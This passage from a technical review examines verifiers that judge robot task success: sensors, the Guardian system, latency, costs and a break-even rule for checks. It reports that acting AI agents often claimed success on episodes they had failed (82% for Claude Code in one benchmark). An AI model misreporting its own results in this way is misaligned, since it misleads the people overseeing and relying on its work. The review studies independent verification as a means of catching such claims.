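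The results still suggest how to give a judge this kind of evidence. With the HDMI cable, the model interpreted a rise in vertical force as a sign that something was blocking the plug, corrected its position, and resumed pushing when the force fell. A model that can draw that inference during the task might also draw it afterwards. Forces written as numbers gave a success rate 20 points higher than images from the touch sensor, and adding the images to the numbers brought no further gain. Liu and colleagues had likewise turned sounds into words before passing them to a language model. The obvious next experiment, which none of these studies tried, is to give a VLM judge the final pictures with and without a written force record and count its misses and false alarms.

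Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) show in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* in which tasks a camera misses the most. They trained versions of one small acting model on the same demonstrations, with and without a wrist camera and with and without touch sensors. Every version also had two other cameras. Each result comes from 60 trials on a real arm.

| Tasks completed | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
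|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch raised success with the bag by 60 points when there was no wrist camera but by only 22 when there was one. Touch and the wrist camera seem to provide some of the same information. When the robot had to put a rigid block in a box, a wrist-camera version succeeded in 15 of 25 trials whether or not it had touch sensors. If verdicts follow the same pattern, touch would help a judge decide whether the robot is holding the marker inside the bag, but would do little to show whether a block is in an open box. This is a guess, because touch may help a robot correct its grip during the task without making the final result clearer.

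### Hidden or misread

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge misses 9 of 30 failures. In 5 of them, the gripper hides the cup from the camera. In the other 4, the picture shows the problem but the judge misreads it. Adding a second camera that has a clear view of the cup in 3 of the 5 hidden cases reduces the misses to 6 at best. Adding a second model that correctly reads 3 of the 4 misread pictures from the original camera also leaves 6. With both changes, 3 misses remain: two where the cup is hidden from both cameras and one where both models misread the picture.

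The position of the second camera therefore matters more than the number of cameras. One gripper can hide the cup from two cameras on the same side of the robot, and a wrist camera moves with the gripper that is in the way. When the view is blocked, a microphone or force sensor adds more than another camera would, because it doesn't need a line of sight. But Yang and colleagues note that the resting signal of their low-cost touch pads changes when someone replaces a pad. If the actor and the verifier use the same pads, the change could mislead both.

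Extra sensors don't remove the other kind of miss if a single model interprets all their data. In the FailBench example, Gemma had three views of the grapes and still relied on the misleading one.

A new judge can also pick up the actor's mistakes through its training labels. About a fifth of the attempts that Chen used to train RoboJev were labelled by other models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both had to give the same verdict confidently after seeing four frames from the main camera, and if Claude Opus 5.5 had also given a verdict, it had to agree. Chen acknowledges that this may not remove mistakes the models share. If GPT-6 Astra controls a robot and RoboJev checks the work, RoboJev has different weights and may have more cameras, but it was trained partly on GPT-6 Astra's own verdicts.

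Most of the added sensors would not reveal that the robot had put the pepper in the cupboard instead of the salt. The force sensor would register a firm placement, the touch pads a steady grip, and the microphone nothing unusual. A second camera would help mainly if the label was hidden in the first picture.

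## Guardian: what a separate verifier adds on a running robot, and what it costs

Most of the judges discussed so far graded recordings, so their verdicts didn't affect what the robot did. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) puts a judge inside a working robot system, where a verdict of failure makes the robot try again. The experiments test whether an imperfect judge still helps a robot finish more tasks.

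### A check after every step

The robot system is 3D-LOTUS++, in which a language model splits an instruction into subtasks and a separate model produces the movements. Guardian is a VLM with about 8 billion parameters. Before the robot moves, Guardian uses the instruction, the proposed plan and a front view of the scene to judge whether the plan is right. After each subtask, it uses pictures from before and after, taken by several cameras where available, to judge whether the subtask succeeded. It needs the earlier pictures because a single picture of an open drawer can't show whether the robot opened it.

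If the verdict is success, the robot goes on to the next subtask. If it is failure, the system makes a new plan or repeats the subtask, up to three times. Guardian writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and the planner gets that reasoning as a hint about what went wrong.

Guardian has different weights from the models that plan and act, and it judges success without their history. But it probably has no separate source of evidence, because the real robot has only three cameras.

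Pacaud and colleagues trained the VLM InternVL3-8B on about 31,000 examples, about half of them failures. In simulation, they created failures by altering successful attempts so that, for example, the gripper missed the object or never closed. With real recordings, they changed the description of the subtask or replaced the last image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened.

On four test sets, three of them its developers' own, Guardian caught 76% of failed subtasks and wrongly rejected 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the object ended up in the wrong place or state. It is less reliable on other tests, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.63 in FailBench.

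### More finished tasks

The simulated test covered ten tasks that were not in Guardian's training data, with 100 episodes each. The real robot arm put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half of the real episodes, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

| | Simulation: mean success | Real arm, undisturbed | Real arm, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
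| No verifier | 45% | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 49% | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, no written reasoning | 51% | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 54% | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Guardian's benefit is clearest when someone disturbs the scene. In 60 undisturbed runs, it added ten successes, barely more than chance might produce. In simulation, almost half of the nine-point gain came from two tasks, opening a top drawer (54% to 75%) and sliding a block to a target (7% to 31%).

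With the untrained model as verifier, the robot did worse at all three real tasks when nobody interfered. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure, but the drop was six successes in 60 runs, which could also be chance. The same model helped in simulation and in the real runs where someone interfered.

Catching a failure helps only if a retry succeeds. Without a verifier, the simulated robot lifted a red duck in 38% of episodes. Guardian raised this to 42%. If it had caught 76% of the failures and each of three retries had the same 38% chance of success, the rate would have been about 68%, ignoring false alarms. Either Guardian caught far fewer failures on this task or, more likely, the retries tended to fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem with automatic correction in RUIBench.

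These results compare a separate verifier with no verifier, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain if the planner judged the same pictures itself. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison, because one VLM plans, acts, monitors and verifies, with different context for each role. Removing the verifier lowered success from 66.7% to 60.0%, probably a difference of two to four episodes. Removing the ability to replan lowered it to 36.7%.

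### Undoing finished work

A false alarm from the verifier can make a robot fail at a step it had already finished. Suppose the robot has just put a red cup inside a blue one, and the verifier wrongly reports that the red cup is still on the table. The robot pulls the red cup out and tries to place it again, and this time the blue cup may tip over.

As an invented example, suppose the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 such steps, and a repeated step works 60% of the time. A weak verifier catches half of the failures and rejects 40% of the successes. The robot would then repeat 10 failed steps, repairing 6, and 32 successful steps, spoiling about 13. It would end with 73 successes instead of 80. With Guardian's measured rates, it would repair about 9 failures and spoil about 3 successes, and end with 86.

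Now suppose someone keeps moving the cups, so that the robot succeeds in 20 steps and fails in 80. The weak verifier sends back 40 of the failures, and the robot repairs 24 of them. It also sends back 8 of the successes, and the robot spoils about 3 of those. The number of successful steps rises from 20 to 41. A poor verifier can therefore help a robot that usually fails, even if it would harm one that usually succeeds. The real-arm results show the same pattern.

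### How long a verdict takes

A verifier can take from a fraction of a second to many seconds. The accuracies in this table are comparable only within each paper, because the two papers used different questions.

| | Time per verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian trained with reasoning, verdict only | 0.68 s | 81% |
| Guardian, reasoning first | 4.3 s | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in MotorMind | 0.28 s | 65% |
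| Cosmos3-Nano, in MotorMind | 3.0 s | 62.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in MotorMind | 8.7 s | 82.5% |

Writing out its reasoning makes Guardian six times slower and only two percentage points more accurate on finished subtasks. Guardian keeps most of the benefit if it is trained on written reasoning but gives its verdict without writing any. The MotorMind rows come from 80 questions about whether a subgoal was complete. The slowest model was also the most accurate on these questions, but Cosmos3-Nano took ten times as long as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and was no more accurate. RoboJev, Chen's specialist judge, takes about as long as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

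Two other systems are relevant here only for their time and computing requirements, because they check actions or plans before the robot carries them out and never judge whether it has finished the task. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a verifier chooses between two short sequences of movements each time the VLA plans.

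| | Median time per decision | Slowest 5% take at least |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 0.68 s | 0.76 s |
| With a compact verifier | 0.72 s | 0.80 s |
| With GPT-6 Astra | 7.4 s | 10.3 s |
| With GPT-5 | 27.7 s | 46.9 s |

These times include the simulator and, for the GPT models, the wait for the network and the server. The compact verifier has under a million parameters and adds less than 0.04 seconds per check, but each task needs its own version, trained on 100 attempts with known outcomes. If a check ran at every decision in the longest simulated episodes, which have 65 decisions, the compact verifier would add about 2 seconds per episode and GPT-6 Astra more than 7 minutes.

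*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) checks whole plans by predicting what the scene would look like after each step. On a real arm, this raised the time per planning call from 3.4 to 24.0 seconds and the average episode from 81 to 109 seconds. In simulation, one predicted sequence took only 0.08 seconds, so most of the added time on the robot probably went to other work, such as fitting a simulated scene to each camera picture, which takes several seconds. A judge's response time can likewise be a small part of the delay if the pictures must first be collected, converted and sent.

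### An 8-second check after a 38-second task

In RUIBench, a scripted robot takes 38 seconds per task on average, and a leading model takes about 8 seconds to reply. If the robot waits for one verdict after each task, the time per task grows by 21%, from 38 to 46 seconds, and the robot finishes 78 tasks an hour instead of 95.

The same check adds proportionally less time when the actor is slow. Claude Code needed a median of 21 replies per episode in RUIBench, or 168 seconds of waiting for the model, so one more reply would add less than 5% to that wait. A faster judge also reduces the added time. Guardian's 4.3 seconds would add 11% to the 38-second task, and RoboJev's 0.26 seconds would add less than 1%.

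Each check adds to the delay. If the 38-second task has five subtasks, and Guardian checks the plan and each subtask, it runs six checks. These add 26 seconds (68%) with written reasoning, or 4 seconds (11%) without it.

### Checking while the robot moves on

A robot can keep moving during a check. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor that runs while the robot carries out its current action. Each check takes about 27 milliseconds of computing but delays the controller by only 0.008 milliseconds. The robot arm in the paper's test starts a new action every 100 milliseconds, and none of 500 measured steps missed its deadline.

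The same approach can work when the judge takes 8 seconds to return a verdict. The robot photographs the cup on the shelf, then goes to fetch the next one while the judge evaluates the pictures. If the next movement lasts at least 8 seconds and the verdict is success, the check causes no delay.

When the verdict is failure, the robot has already spent 8 seconds acting as though the first task had succeeded, and it may have to put down the second cup and go back to the first. If one task in ten fails, the judge makes no mistakes, and going back adds 20 seconds, the robot loses an average of 2 seconds per task by moving on, compared with 8 by waiting every time. Moving on is better as long as going back adds less than 80 seconds.

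Some movements, such as pouring water into the cup, can't practically be undone, so the robot should wait for the verifier's verdict before making them. The timing of the pictures also matters, because the gripper may hide the cup until it withdraws, and the next movement may change the scene.

The system also has to handle late verdicts. In MotorMind, a background monitor can cancel queued movements, but the robot finishes the current one before it stops. Cancelling the queued movements can prevent the robot from placing an object it should never have picked up. MotorMind discards any warning that arrives after its subtask has ended, so an old warning can't interrupt new work. A completion check that overlaps the next step would need a different rule, because its verdict always arrives after the subtask it judges has ended. The system would have to record which step each verdict refers to.

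*Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) uses the same idea within a single long sequence of movements. In one example, a verifier detected that the robot had failed to grasp a bowl. The system discarded the remaining movements and called the VLA again, and the second grasp worked.

Another way to save time is to call the verifier less often. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) uses a VLM to judge completion only when the gripper and arm readings suggest that the robot has grasped or released something. It also checks only the last state before the robot drives somewhere else. If the robot has finished but the readings don't show it, the VLM isn't called, and the robot may keep working until it runs out of time.

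### Paying for computers and sensors

The computing for one verdict can cost less than a cent. Chen estimates that RoboJev costs $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts on a data-centre graphics processor (an Nvidia H100) rented at $2.69 an hour. At that rental price, Guardian's 4.3 seconds would cost about a third of a cent. Chen's estimate leaves out the cost of preparing the video and any time the processor is idle.

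Idle time can account for most of the cost. If a robot has a rented processor to itself, the processor works for a quarter of a second during each 38-second task and is otherwise idle. This raises the cost per task from 0.02 cents to about 2.9 cents, roughly 150 times as much. Sharing the processor among many robots would avoid most of the increase, but their requests would sometimes have to queue.

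Commercial models charge by use, so idle time costs nothing. In RUIBench, an average episode cost $1.06 for Claude Code and $1.66 for Codex. Dividing by the median number of replies gives roughly 5 to 7 cents for one more check by the acting model. The last reply may cost more, because the model has a longer history to process by then. A judge with a fresh context doesn't need that history, so its verdict could cost less than the acting model's.

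Running the judge on the robot itself is harder. RoboJev's weights take up about 55 GB, and Chen intends it for a processor with 80 GB of memory. Guardian's weights would need about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. A small robot would often have to send its pictures to a server. Hsieh and colleagues' real robot does this even for its acting model, and it sends each request slightly before it runs out of planned movements to hide some of the network delay.

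The useful cost figure for a camera or other sensor is its price divided by the number of tasks it will serve. At an assumed $1,000 including mount and installation, an extra camera costs 1 cent per task over 100,000 tasks in a factory, and about 9 cents per task on a household robot that does ten tasks a day for three years. The cost of a wrist force sensor can be calculated the same way. A touch-sensitive fingertip may wear out sooner. At the same price, one that lasted 10,000 tasks would cost 10 cents per task.

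Guardian's accuracy on finished subtasks was 72% with one camera view and 83% with several. But when Pacaud and colleagues combined the views into one image, as some earlier systems do, accuracy was only 74%. To benefit much from extra cameras, a robot's owner therefore also needs a verifier that can process each image separately.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth having if the failures it catches would have cost more than the check does. Per task, the condition is:

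*F* × *C* × *L* > *D* + (1 − *F*) × *A* × *R* + *E*

- *F* is the failure rate.
- *C* is the share of failures that the check newly catches, meaning those that nobody would otherwise have noticed in time.
- *L* is how much more an unnoticed failure costs than one caught at once.
- *D* is the cost of the delay.
- *A* is the false-alarm rate, and *R* is the cost of each false alarm.
- *E* is the cost of equipment and computing.

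Two hypothetical robots differ only in what a failure costs, and all the figures here are assumptions. One puts toys in a box, and an unnoticed failure costs 50 cents of someone's time. The other screws caps onto chemical vials, and a loose cap costs $50 in lost material and cleaning. One task in ten fails, and the check newly catches 60% of the failures. Robot time is worth half a cent per second, so an 8-second wait costs 4 cents. The check also rejects 5% of successes, and each false alarm costs 40 cents in repeated and sometimes spoiled work. Equipment and computing cost 1 cent.

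| Per task | Toy left outside its box | Loose cap on a vial |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching failures | 3.0 cents | 300 cents |
| Delay | 4.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| False alarms | 1.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Equipment and computing | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |
| Net result | −3.8 cents | +293.2 cents |

The check breaks even when an unnoticed failure costs $1.13. For the toys, running the check during the robot's next movement removes the wait, which costs 4 cents. If the robot then needs another 20 seconds to go back after each alarm, the loss shrinks to just under 1 cent per task.

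The break-even cost depends heavily on how often the actor already reports its own failures. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed RUIBench episodes. A fresh judge that caught 70% of those false claims, as one did on the 23 tasks in Bai and colleagues' test, would newly catch about 57% of all failures, close to the figure assumed here. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in only 15% of its failures on CodeActionBench, so the same judge would newly catch about 10% of its failures, and the break-even cost would rise from $1.13 to about $6.50.

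The break-even cost also rises if the judge works less well on the owner's robot than in its developers' tests. If it caught 40% of failures instead of 60% and rejected 14% of successes instead of 5%, its balanced accuracy would be 0.63, and an unnoticed failure would have to cost about $2.50 for the check to break even.

Checking is harder to justify when failures are rare, even if each one is costly. If only one vial in 1,000 has a loose cap, the original check saves 3 cents per task and costs 7 cents. In 1,000 tasks, it raises about 50 false alarms and catches, on average, 0.6 real failures. An owner might still want the check if a loose cap could poison someone, but *L* should then be far higher than $50.

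The rule also gives the highest price worth paying for a sensor. Suppose a force sensor lasts for 10,000 tasks and lets the judge catch another 10% of failures, with no extra delay or false alarms. If one task in ten fails, the sensor saves 50 cents per vial and is worth up to $5,000. On the robot that puts away toys, it saves half a cent per task and is worth at most $50.
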